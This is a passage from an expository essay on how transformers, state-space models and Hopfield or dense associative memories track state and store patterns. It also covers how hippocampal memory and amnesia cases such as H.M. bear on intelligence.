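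The limit also comes from the parallelism that makes transformers quick to train, so *The Parallelism Tradeoff* predicts that any architecture suited to training at massive scale will probably have similar limits. If so, developers couldn't avoid them by switching to another highly parallel design.

### Swapping five balls

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates the problem with a list of swaps. Suppose five cups in a row hold balls A, B, C, D and E. Somebody swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then of cups 3 and 5, then of cups 2 and 4. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA, and finally to CDEBA. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the final row is EDABC instead, so it isn't enough to count how often each swap occurs. But there are only 120 possible arrangements, so an ordinary recurrent model can follow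 a list of any length by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap.

A light switch is easier to track because only the number of flips matters. If it is odd, the light has changed. A fixed number of such counting operations is still enough for up to four balls but, assuming the conjecture, not for five, for the same algebraic reason that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any other task in this family, because each of the others can be converted into it.

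Even so, the swaps can be combined in parallel. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds one remains. A transformer can therefore compute the result if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the list's length. No single transformer handles every length in one pass, but a slightly deeper one handles a list twice as long.

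State-space models are recurrent models with a simplified update,

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $h$ is the state, $x_i$ the input and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are tables of numbers. Leaving out the nonlinear function makes it possible to train them in parallel. Some researchers expected them to follow changing situations better than transformers, since they carry a state forward. Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known examples, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC⁰. S4 uses the same $A$ at every step. Mamba varies it, but only in a form that shrinks or enlarges each number in the state separately. A swap has to move a number from one place to another. When the researchers let the input determine the whole of $A_i$, the limit disappeared.

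They then trained each kind of model on a closely related task with 60 arrangements and recorded how many layers it needed for 90 per cent accuracy. The ordinary recurrent model and the modified state-space model needed only one layer at every length. The transformer needed more layers as the lists grew, and so did S4 and Mamba, which have a recurrent form but lack the kind of update the task requires.

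Recurrent models have their own limit, which can be proved without relying on a conjecture. A state of a million bits can't exactly record more than a million random coin tosses, so a model with a fixed-size state will fail to copy some longer texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that newer recurrent designs can track state but still have this weakness in recall, which later experiments measure. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text.

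Some tasks need both abilities. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes one called "state-based recall", in which a model has to follow updates to a pointer and then fetch the item in the text that the pointer indicates. Under the standard assumptions, neither a pure transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet, which is a recurrent model, can express the full problem, but a hybrid of the two can. This is good evidence for the structure view, as long as the model has to answer in one pass.

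### Writing the steps down

A language model can use more than one pass to reach an answer. In a chain of thought, it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before it answers. With the five cups, it can write the new arrangement after every swap. Each step then requires only the last arrangement and the next swap, however many swaps there are.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much chain-of-thought steps add to what a transformer can compute. Their positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the model rescales its vectors.

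| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything that a finite automaton can, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine without a tape. At each step it writes down the symbol the machine would write and the direction it would move. To recover the symbol at the current position, it adds up all the moves so far, uses query-key matching to look up the most recent step at which the machine was in the same position, and reads the symbol written then. An associative memory, together with room to write, therefore lets a fixed stack of layers act as a general computer.

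An advocate of capacity can accurately count chain of thought as extra inference compute, because the parameters and operations are the same. An advocate of structure can just as accurately call it a change in architecture, because the output now returns as input, which gives the transformer a loop that it lacked. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each written token to a recurrent state. But a critic who cites the one-pass theorems against current reasoning systems is criticising a way of running transformers that their developers have largely given up for hard problems.

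The loop adds work because written steps lengthen the text, and a transformer's work, unlike a recurrent model's, grows with the square of the length. The two architectures then differ in how fast their work grows rather than in kind. Polynomial time can also be very long, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer that many times would probably be intractable in practice.

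Writing may not be the most efficient way to loop. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly without turning them into words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that such a model can carry out any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when the number of rounds is only logarithmic. For the cups, it could combine the swaps in pairs.

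Chain of thought also helps roughly where the theory suggests. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a study that combined an analysis of more than 100 papers with new experiments on 14 models. The study found gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and a negligible or negative effect on questions of common sense and factual knowledge.

### Theorems and practical lengths

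An impossibility theorem of this kind guarantees only that a model will fail at some length, which may be longer than anyone uses. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) describes a transformer that reasons through $k$ steps with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so 11 layers are enough for a thousand steps and 21 for a million. Positive results can be just as far from practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the proofs that transformers can imitate any Turing machine assume unlimited room, whereas real context windows are bounded, at 256,000 tokens for example. If each swap and the arrangement written after it took one token each, a window of that size would be full after 128,000 swaps.

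Transformers fail on some problems that are well within the limits set by the theorems. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers seem to need to write out steps even to multiply numbers or decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, although both problems are in TC⁰.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested four levels of difficulty, each based on an operation in a computer program. At the easiest level, a variable keeps the first value it receives. At the second it may receive new values, at the third its new value may depend on its old one (as in $x = x + 5$), and at the hardest two variables may swap values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones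 they fell to chance once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This shows that letting a model write steps does not guarantee that it will work reliably over a long input. No theorem predicts the failure, because models that write enough steps could in principle solve all four levels. Any of these models could also write a ten-line program that tracks the variables perfectly.

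### Representing a solution and learning it

All these theorems concern whether suitable parameters exist, not whether training finds them. In the experiment with 60 arrangements, Merrill and colleagues also tried an easier task that circuits in TC⁰ can solve. Transformers and Mamba still needed more layers for longer lists. The architectures may be unable to represent the fixed-depth solution, or training may fail to find it, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

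The theory is clearer for Gated DeltaNet. Swapping two numbers leaves their sum unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference, so one version of the model allows its update to reverse signs. With this change it can represent every finite tracking task at any length. The state-tracking benchmark's experiments included such a model, with 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 operations. At the hardest level it learned those lengths perfectly and kept working up to about ten times the training length. A transformer of the same size didn't fully master even the lengths it had trained on. So the architecture made a large difference, but a much smaller one than the theoretical gap between a model that can handle any length and one that can't.

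Small errors can explain failures of this sort. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) suggests that part of a learned state may vanish or explode over a long sequence because the update doesn't quite preserve its size. If each step shrinks the state by one per cent, less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after a thousand steps.

Models occasionally do better than a proof implies they can. Gated DeltaNet without sign reversal succeeded on the benchmark's third level, which includes periodic problems similar to checking whether a string has an even length. An earlier proof had implied that the model could not do this simple check. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the researchers found a construction that uses rounding errors to do what exact arithmetic rules out.

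The result hardest to reconcile with the structure view comes from models trained on general text. A hybrid and a pure transformer, each with seven billion parameters, scored no better than chance on the hardest level at every length tested. The hybrid's recurrent layers can represent swaps of any length, but ordinary training had not taught it to use them for this task.

Finding a program can, in principle, take more computation than running it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the point that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist and still be intractable to find.

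## How an associative memory stores and recalls

The transformer that imitates a Turing machine has to look up an earlier step in its own text, and it finds that step by its content. An ordinary program finds data by address, so it retrieves something unrelated if the address is off by one.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, illustrates recall by content using a stored reference to a physics article by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. An associative memory would return the whole reference, including the journal and page, from "& Wannier, (1941)". An ideal one would return it even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)". Software can do this on ordinary hardware by comparing the cue with every stored reference in turn. Hopfield wanted to know whether recall by content could arise from many simple connected units without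 such a search.

### The Hopfield network

A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each connected to all the others. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield's paper used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the algebra simpler.) A memory is a pattern of values, one for each unit, like the black and white pixels of a small picture. All the memories are stored in the same weights on the connections.

To set the weight between two units, go through the memories one by one. Add 1 for each memory in which the two units have the same value and subtract 1 for each in which they differ:

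$$w_{ij}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu},\qquad w_{ii}=0.$$

Here $\xi_i^{\mu}$ is the value of unit $i$ in memory $\mu$, and $K$ is the number of memories. Researchers call this a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connections between nerve cells change when the cells are active together.

Recall starts by setting the units to the cue, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The network then updates its units. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the sum:

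$$h_i=\sum_{j}w_{ij}s_j,\qquad s_i\leftarrow \text{sign}(h_i).$$

The process ends when no unit changes any more. To prove that it does end, Hopfield borrowed a quantity from the physics of magnets, the energy of a state:

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}s_is_j.$$

The network's energy, which is unrelated to electricity consumption, is low when units joined by a positive weight have equal values and units joined by a negative weight have opposite ones. A unit flips only when its value has the opposite sign to its weighted sum $h_i$, so each flip lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$. Because the network has a finite number of states, the energy can't keep falling forever, and the network stops in a state where no single flip would lower it further.

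The same formula shows why the network tends to stop at a memory. The overlap between a state and a memory is the number of units that agree minus the number that disagree. The energy equals minus half the sum of the squared overlaps, plus a constant, so states close to a memory have low energy. The starting states that lead to a particular memory form its basin of attraction.

According to Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, the proof requires that the weights be symmetric, so that unit 3 affects unit 5 exactly as much as unit 5 affects unit 3, and that the units update one at a time. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the network will reach some low point, which may not be the memory the cue came from. Dehghani also notes that several researchers had built associative or recurrent networks before 1982. Hopfield's contribution was to combine them with an energy that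 explains why recall settles.

### Two memories in six units

Take six units and store two patterns:

$$A=(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1),\qquad B=(1,-1,1,-1,1,-1).$$

In both patterns, units 1 and 3 have the same value, so the weight between them is $1+1=2$. Units 1 and 4 differ in both, which gives −2. Units 1 and 2 agree in $A$ and differ in $B$, so their weight is 0. The full set is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2&-2&0&-2\\0&0&0&0&-2&0\\2&0&0&-2&0&-2\\-2&0&-2&0&0&2\\0&-2&0&0&0&0\\-2&0&-2&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

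The cue is $A$ with its first unit flipped, $(-1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)$. Updating all the units once gives:

| Unit | Value in the cue | Weighted sum (zero weights left out) | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2(1) − 2(−1) − 2(−1) = 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2(−1) = 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2(−1) − 2(−1) − 2(−1) = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2(−1) − 2(1) + 2(−1) = −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −2(1) = −2 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | −2(−1) − 2(1) + 2(−1) = −2 | −1 |

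The new state is $A$. Unit 1 was wrong, and the units that matched it in both memories, or opposed it in both, corrected it. The energy fell from −2 to −14. Another update changes nothing, and updating the units one at a time, in any order, gives the same result.

The network can also fail. The state $(1,-1,1,-1,-1,-1)$ differs from $A$ only in unit 2 and from $B$ only in unit 5, so it cues both equally well. The network recalls $A$ if unit 2 updates before unit 5, and $B$ if unit 5 updates first. If all the units update at the same moment, units 2 and 5 flip back and forth together and the network never settles, which is why the proof assumes that units update one at a time.

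Larger networks can correct many errors at once. In a simulation of 400 units with 18 random memories, Dehghani flipped 28 per cent of one memory, and the network restored every unit. The simulation ran as an ordinary program, which is further evidence against Stephen's claim that digital storage is too specific.

### The storage limit

In the classical network, recall of random memories breaks down beyond about 0.138 memories per unit, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138.

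The cause is interference. Suppose the 1,000 units are in the state of a stored memory. That memory contributes about 1,000 to each unit's sum, in the right direction. An unrelated memory matches the current state in about half of the units. The numbers of matching and mismatching units typically differ by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the memory shifts each unit's sum by about 32 in an effectively random direction. The shifts from 137 such memories partly cancel and typically add up to about 370. A correct unit flips only if their total exceeds 1,000 in the wrong direction, which happens to roughly four units in a thousand.

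Even four errors can cause more, because each wrong unit changes the sums of all the others. The simple estimate leaves out this feedback, so it doesn't produce the figure of 0.138. Dehghani credits that figure to the physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, whose later calculation includes the feedback. Hopfield had reported a limit of about 0.15 from simulations with 30 and 100 units.

Hopfield found that adding new memories beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable, unless the network has some way of forgetting. Capping the size of the weights is enough to make the network keep recent memories and lose older ones.

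Even below the limit, the network has stable states that nobody stored. Each memory has a mirror image, with all signs reversed, that is also stable because reversing every value leaves the energy unchanged. Other stable states mix memories. For example, a pattern can give each unit the value it has in at least two of three random memories. In a large network, this pattern agrees with each of the three in about three-quarters of the units. Its energy is only about three-quarters as far below zero as a true memory's, but it can still be a low point where recall stops. In Hopfield's network of 30 units with five memories, about 85 per cent of random starting states led to a stored memory and 10 per cent to stable states with no obvious meaning. Similar memories could also interfere with each other. With 100 units, two memories that differed in only 10 units often fused into one.

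The figure of 0.138 allows a few wrong units in each recalled pattern. For recall without errors, *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) cites limits of $N/(2\log N)$ memories if one chosen memory has to be stable and $N/(4\log N)$ if all of them have to be. For 1,000 units, these limits are about 72 and 36 memories. The limit also depends on the learning rule. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) states that a rule that removes the correlations between memories raises the limit from $0.138N$ to $N$, about seven times as many, with the same units and connections.

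### A steeper energy function

Krotov and Hopfield attribute the interference to the form of the energy function. In the classical network, each memory's contribution to the energy grows with the square of its overlap with the network's current state. With 100 units, the correct memory has an overlap of 100 and contributes 10,000, while an unrelated one has an overlap of about 10 and contributes 100. A hundred unrelated memories together contribute as much as the correct one. If contributions grew with the fourth power, the correct memory would contribute 100 million and an unrelated one 10,000, so it would take ten thousand unrelated memories to match the correct one.

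A dense associative memory replaces the square with a steeper function $F$:

$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}s_i\Big).$$

The inner sum is the overlap with memory $\mu$. As before, a unit takes whichever value gives the lower energy. If $F(x)=x^2$, this is the Hopfield network. If $F(x)=x^n$, the number of memories the network can hold grows as $N^{n-1}$, which is $N$ for the square and $N^2$ for the cube. Demircigil and colleagues proved a version of this result for a closely related model.

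They then replaced the power with an exponential, $F(x)=e^x$, and proved that capacity becomes exponential, up to about $2^{N/2}$. For 100 units that is about $10^{15}$ memories. At that load, though, the network can recall a memory only if the cue is already almost perfect. The proof shows that the network can store fewer memories if it has to correct more errors. For 100 units, the formula allows about 100 million memories if a tenth of the cue's units are wrong, about 15,000 if a fifth are wrong, and about 60 if three-tenths are wrong. These figures are only indicative, because the theorem concerns very large networks, but the trade-off explains why specialists describe the model so differently. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, say that it keeps large basins of attraction, which is true well below the maximum load. Ramsauer,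 Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, say that the radius of attraction vanishes, which is true at the maximum load.

A steeper function can also change which tasks a network can do. Krotov and Hopfield used three units to store the four correct states of two switches and a lamp, where the lamp should be on when exactly one switch is on. With 1 for on and −1 for off, the product of the three values is −1 in every correct state and 1 in every incorrect one. The squared energy is the same for all eight possible states, so it doesn't distinguish the correct ones. The cubed energy is 24 times the product, so all four correct states are minima, and the network holds more memories than it has units. Pairwise weights among these three units can't separate the correct states from the incorrect ones, but they can if the network has an additional hidden unit. The steeper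 function therefore makes a new task possible only when the network is limited to three units.

The benefit was much smaller on a practical task. Krotov and Hopfield trained such networks, each with 2,000 learned memories, to recognise handwritten digits. Networks using the square had error rates of about 1.6 per cent, and those using the cube had slightly lower rates. They found that a moderate power works best, because with a very high power a single memory dominates and the network can't combine features from several.

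### What the extra memories cost

A square multiplies the values of two units at a time, so it needs only one weight for each pair. A cube multiplies three at a time and needs a weight for every group of three, and a fourth power needs one for every group of four. The next table applies Krotov and colleagues' capacity formula to a network of 100 units, with about a 0.5% chance of error per unit.

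| Energy function | Memories | Weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | about 15 | 4,950 pairs | 0.30 |
| Cube | about 500 | 161,700 groups of three | 0.31 |
| Fourth power | about 10,000 | 3,921,225 groups of four | 0.26 |

The last column shows the number of bits stored per weight, which is the number of memories times their 100 bits, divided by the number of weights. Although the steeper functions store far more per unit, they store about the same amount per weight.

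A single connection that joins more than two units is also difficult to build. A chip would need extra circuits, and as Krotov and colleagues note, a biological synapse connects two neurons and carries signals in only one direction. An alternative is to add a hidden unit for every memory. Each hidden unit measures the overlap between the current state and its memory, applies the steep function, and passes the result back through ordinary pairwise connections. But 10,000 memories then need 10,000 hidden units, so the capacity is again at most proportional to the total number of units.

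The exponential model has no compact set of weights. *Mnemosyne* (2023) points out that the model must store every memory explicitly, and that its computing time grows in proportion to the number of memories. A list of $10^{15}$ patterns of 100 bits would fill about 12.5 million gigabytes. The exponential result therefore describes how many patterns the network can tell apart if there is enough storage to hold them.

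*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) proposes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. A network with a limited number of weights, each of limited precision, can't hold enough information to specify exponentially many unrelated patterns, so the memories have to share parts. Similarly, a children's book with ten heads, ten bodies and ten pairs of legs on separate flaps can make a thousand figures from thirty drawings.

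The number of memories a network can store also depends on how many units are active in each one. In the examples so far, half the units are active. If only a few are, different memories seldom share units, so they interfere less. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) finds that with interactions among $n$ units, the number of sparse memories can grow as $N^n/(\log N)^n$, compared with $N^{n-1}$ when half the units are active. Each sparse memory carries less information, so the gain in total information is smaller than the gain in the number of memories.

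### Completing a pattern and linking two items

Pattern completion restores $A$ from a cue that is a damaged copy of $A$. But much of what people call association links two different things. In an example from Krotov and colleagues, the picture of a strawberry brings back its taste.

A completion network can make such links if each memory contains both items. In the digit experiment, each memory consisted of 784 pixels and 10 units for the digit's name. The researchers fixed the pixels and let the network fill in the name. But every item and its partner must be stored together as one pattern, and the network measures similarity over both.

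Earlier associative networks linked one pattern directly to another, and Hopfield explains a weakness of those that only multiplied and added. If such a network has learned to produce output 1 for stimulus 1 and output 2 for stimulus 2, a cue that is 60 per cent stimulus 1 and 40 per cent stimulus 2 produces a 60–40 blend of the outputs, which is usually meaningless. A Hopfield network would probably settle on output 1. Hopfield also tried to make each memory lead to the next by adding asymmetric weights, but he could not get beyond four states, and the network didn't follow even those faithfully.

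A key-value memory handles links more directly by giving each item a key, used to find it, and a value, which holds its content. As in attention, recall matches a query against the keys and mixes the values. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are now keys, the value of $A$ is a telephone number and the value of $B$ is an address. The damaged cue from the earlier example has an overlap of 4 with $A$ and 0 with $B$. Exponential weights, scaled to add up to one, are then about 0.98 and 0.02, so the result is almost entirely the telephone number.

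With separate keys, interference depends only on how similar the keys are. A network that completes patterns might merge two people's telephone numbers if they differ by one digit, but a key-value memory can keep them apart by giving each person a very different key. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a dense associative memory with continuous values and exponential weights performs the same computation as a transformer's attention.

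Exponential weights never reach zero, so a little of every other value remains in the result. If several keys match the query about equally well, recall returns an average of their values. In *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) replaced the exponential weighting with one that sets weak matches to zero. They proved that their network, which completes patterns, can return a stored pattern exactly in a single step if the patterns are far enough apart and the cue is close enough to one of them. The network can still store exponentially many patterns.

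### Capacity and structure together

Suppose a network has 100 units, and the square in its energy function is replaced with a fourth power. It can now hold about 10,000 memories instead of 15. The number of units hasn't changed, so by that measure of size the gain comes entirely from structure. But the network now has almost 800 times as many weights, and if size is measured in weights, the increase in size accounts for the whole gain. Both descriptions are correct. Working out how much an associative memory can hold therefore requires knowing how its units interact, not only its size.

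A classical network can also hold 10,000 memories if it has about 72,000 units. The number of units it needs grows in proportion to the number of memories, whereas in the fourth-power design it grows only with the cube root of that number.

The improved learning rule shows most clearly why capacity shouldn't be treated as a separate quantity. It stores about seven times as many memories as the Hebbian rule without changing the units, the connections or the energy's dependence on pairs of units. Estimating how much a brain can store therefore requires a count of its neurons and assumptions about how they connect, how many are active at once and how learning changes the connections.

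## What associative memory does in human thinking

A driver who uses the same car park every day has to remember today's space rather than yesterday's. The two memories are almost identical, since they share the building, the car and the time of morning. Hopfield's network often fused memories this similar. People occasionally do too, but they usually remember where the car is.

### Separating and completing memories

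Memory for events depends on the hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe. The hippocampus has to do two conflicting things. Pattern separation gives similar events different codes, so that you don't confuse today's parking space with yesterday's. Pattern completion recovers a whole memory from part of it, so that seeing the ticket machine reminds you where you parked.

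A sparse code, in which only a few cells are active at once, makes separation easier. If each event activated a random 100 out of 10,000 cells, two events would share about one active cell, however similar they were. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025), a review that connects neuroscience with machine learning, describes hippocampal codes as highly sparse. It cites a study of birds that hide food. The birds' hippocampal cells had a distinct activity pattern for each of more than 100 hiding places, and even for separate caches at the same place. The pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food.

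If the code were random for every input, though, a slightly different view of the ticket machine would retrieve nothing. The hippocampus therefore has to ignore small differences and exaggerate larger ones. According to one proposal, a part called the dentate gyrus separates patterns, and another part, CA3, completes them by settling into a stored pattern, much as a Hopfield network does. Gershman and his co-authors think it equally possible that a loop between the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex does this instead.

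Learning can also make the neural patterns for overlapping memories less alike. In an experiment on overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the shared stretches gradually became less similar than the patterns for places that were actually different. The more the patterns for the shared stretches diverged, the better participants told the routes apart.

### Fast and slow learning

The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the brain needs two learners. The hippocampus records single events quickly, while the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, slowly picks up what many events have in common. A simple calculation shows why one learner would struggle to do both. Let $m$ be a commuter's estimate of the wait for a bus, $x$ the latest wait and $\eta$ the learning rate:

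$$m\leftarrow m+\eta\,(x-m).$$

The usual wait is 10 minutes, but yesterday a strike made it 60. With $\eta=0.5$, the estimate jumps to 35 minutes, which is too high for an ordinary day. With $\eta=0.01$, it rises only to 10.5, which is sensible but keeps almost no record of the strike. A brain with two stores can keep a memory of the strike in one and the average wait in the other.

In one version of the theory, the hippocampus also replays single memories so that the cortex can learn from them in many small steps. *Tracking the Emergence of Conceptual Knowledge during Human Decision Making* reports experimental evidence that the hippocampus plays a more active role, contributing to new concepts directly by linking related experiences and extracting what they share.

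### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

Gershman and colleagues reinterpret this division of labour as a key-value memory, in which the hippocampus would hold the keys and the neocortex the values. They compare the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't contain the text about it. Separating the two allows keys to be as different from one another as possible while values stay faithful to the content. In a small simulation, they trained keys and values of two numbers each. The keys for two classes of object moved to opposite corners of the space, and the values moved to the numbers that described each class.

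The key-value account builds on an older theory that the hippocampus indexes memories stored in the cortex, and some of the evidence is causal. When someone recalls an event, cortical activity from the original experience returns. This depends on the hippocampus, and recall fails without it. In one experiment, rats received a shock in one chamber and a day later froze only there. After a week they also froze in a different chamber. A brief visit to the original chamber made their fear specific to that chamber again, unless their hippocampus was damaged. On the key-value account, the visit reactivated the right key, which the rats with hippocampal damage lacked.

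The account also offers explanations for several puzzles about memory:

- People forget words from a list within minutes, yet remember some names and faces for decades. In one series of experiments, people had to recall the list before the latest one. The length of the latest list made no difference, as it should have if new words had pushed out old ones. Only the length of the list they were trying to recall mattered, which suggests that its words interfered with each other during retrieval.
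- Some memories become harder to reach without becoming less accurate. When people learned where words had appeared, they later recalled fewer of the locations, but the ones they did recall were as precise as before.
- Lost memories sometimes return. Amnesia after a head injury often shrinks, and animals that have lost a learned response after a drug treatment can recover it without learning it again.
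- People can often tell that they know something they can't recall, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. They can also report that they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. A query might match a key strongly even when the value doesn't come back.

The first three puzzles suggest that forgetting is mostly a failure of retrieval, but explaining them doesn't require separate keys, since interference can block recall in many kinds of associative memory. The last puzzle is better evidence for the key-value account. In many standard models, checking whether something is in memory involves comparing the cue with the stored content, so it can't be done without retrieving at least part of that content. Making a question's wording more familiar also strengthens people's feeling that they know the answer but doesn't help them recall it, as we would expect if the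 feeling came from the match with a key.

Gershman and colleagues illustrate recovery with a network trained first on pictures of digits and then on pictures of clothes. Its accuracy on digits fell from at least 99 per cent to about 9. Training had added one correction after another to the weights, so the researchers could treat the final weights as a sum of those corrections. When they multiplied the corrections from the digit training by a constant, the network could classify digits again without retraining. To do this, they had to know which corrections came from the digits. The weights alone don't contain that information, and the simulation doesn't show how a brain would get it.

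The biological evidence is still thin. The review calls the connections "speculative" and describes an untested prediction that repulsion should be reversible if it changes only the keys. Researchers also have several incompatible ideas about how cells would implement such a memory. One uses astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, and another builds the keys from a fixed scaffold of cells that also map space. Tyulmankov, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Biological learning in key-value memory networks*, devised learning rules that real synapses could plausibly follow. Their network completed patterns as well as a classical Hopfield network, which makes it a workable alternative but does not show that the brain uses it.

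If retrieval is the bottleneck, more storage would do little for human memory. Published estimates of the brain's capacity vary too widely to establish this, from $10^7$ bits (about one digital photograph) to $10^{15}$ bits (125 terabytes, or about six large hard drives). The behavioural evidence is more persuasive, but it shows only that storage is not the limit in people as they are now. People often confuse this with the stronger claim that storage would never be the limit.

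### Why recall might matter for intelligence

People solving a problem seldom have all the relevant information in front of them. A doctor who sees an unusual rash needs to recall a disease she last read about ten years ago, and she can't go through every disease she knows. Associative memory uses the content of the problem, such as the look of the rash, to bring up a few candidates at once.

Analogy requires more from recall. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* describes the usual test format, "A is to B as C is to D", in which the solver works out how A relates to B and applies the same relation to C. The test supplies A, B and C, but an engineer who studies traffic jams and thinks of pressure waves in a pipe has to find A and B in her own memory. Cars and water look nothing alike, so matching surface features would not help her, and she needs a retrieval key that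 captures the relation.

Experts also recognise familiar patterns as single units, or chunks. An expert chess player may see a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one unit, where a beginner sees five pieces. Similarly, the digits 149217891945 are hard to remember until one sees them as three famous years, 1492, 1789 and 1945. Chunking lets people use their large long-term memory to make up for their small working memory.

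The argument is plausible, but it supports only recall by content, which ordinary software can also do, and not any particular biological mechanism. It also treats several kinds of memory as one, even though brain damage can impair some kinds and leave others intact.

### H.M.

On 1 September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. The removal reached a depth of 8 centimetres and probably included the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side. Afterwards H.M. could not recognise the hospital staff or find the bathroom. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, report that half an hour after lunch he couldn't name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten at all. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster.

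His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation. Scoville and Milner thought he might have improved because he was less drowsy. He showed no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning on extensive tests. His memory quotient, a score on which the average is also about 100, was 67, and he scored zero on learning pairs of unrelated words.

The next table compares H.M. with three other patients from the same report and with a later group who had hippocampal damage from childhood.

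| Patient | Hippocampus | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Mostly removed on both sides | 112 | 67 |
| D.C., a doctor | Partly removed on both sides | 122 | 70 |
| M.B. | Mostly removed on both sides | 78 | 60 |
| I.S. | Spared in a smaller operation nearby | 122 | 125 |
| 18 people with developmental amnesia (averages) | 28 to 62 per cent smaller than normal | 95 | 61 |

M.B.'s low IQ is hard to interpret because she had a severe psychiatric illness, as did D.C. and I.S. The results for H.M. and D.C. are clearer, and they show that a person can lose nearly all memory for new events and still score above average on an intelligence test.

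However, H.M. had 27 years to learn language, arithmetic and ways of solving problems before he lost that memory, so his case can't show whether he could have become intelligent without it.

### Growing up with amnesia

Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), in *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory*, described three young people with hippocampal damage, which one suffered at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three forgot daily events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge ranged from low average to average. In one test they had to learn which of 40 circles went with each of 20 pictured objects. Healthy participants needed 1.7 rounds on average. None of the three succeeded in ten rounds, and their answers were barely better than chance. One of them, Beth, had impaired intellectual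 development, but she also had damage to the brain's white matter. Another, Jon, had an IQ of 114 at age 25.

The pattern held in the larger group. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report that the 18 patients had normal working memory, literacy and numeracy, and did very well on vocabulary tests, but their average memory quotient was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. On one visit to the laboratory, Jon found the lift at the underground station out of order and climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, explaining, "I always take the lift!" He knew his routine as a fact but had no memory of that morning.

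The strongest objection comes from Duff, Covington and colleagues, who argue in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020) that hippocampal patients have never shown fully normal learning of new facts. When researchers tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian", he had learned none after 20 rounds, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. Healthy participants needed about seven. People with developmental amnesia also learn more slowly than controls in the laboratory, and do worst when they have to recall something without cues after one or two exposures. Vocabulary tests don't reveal this slower learning, because people meet common words thousands of times.

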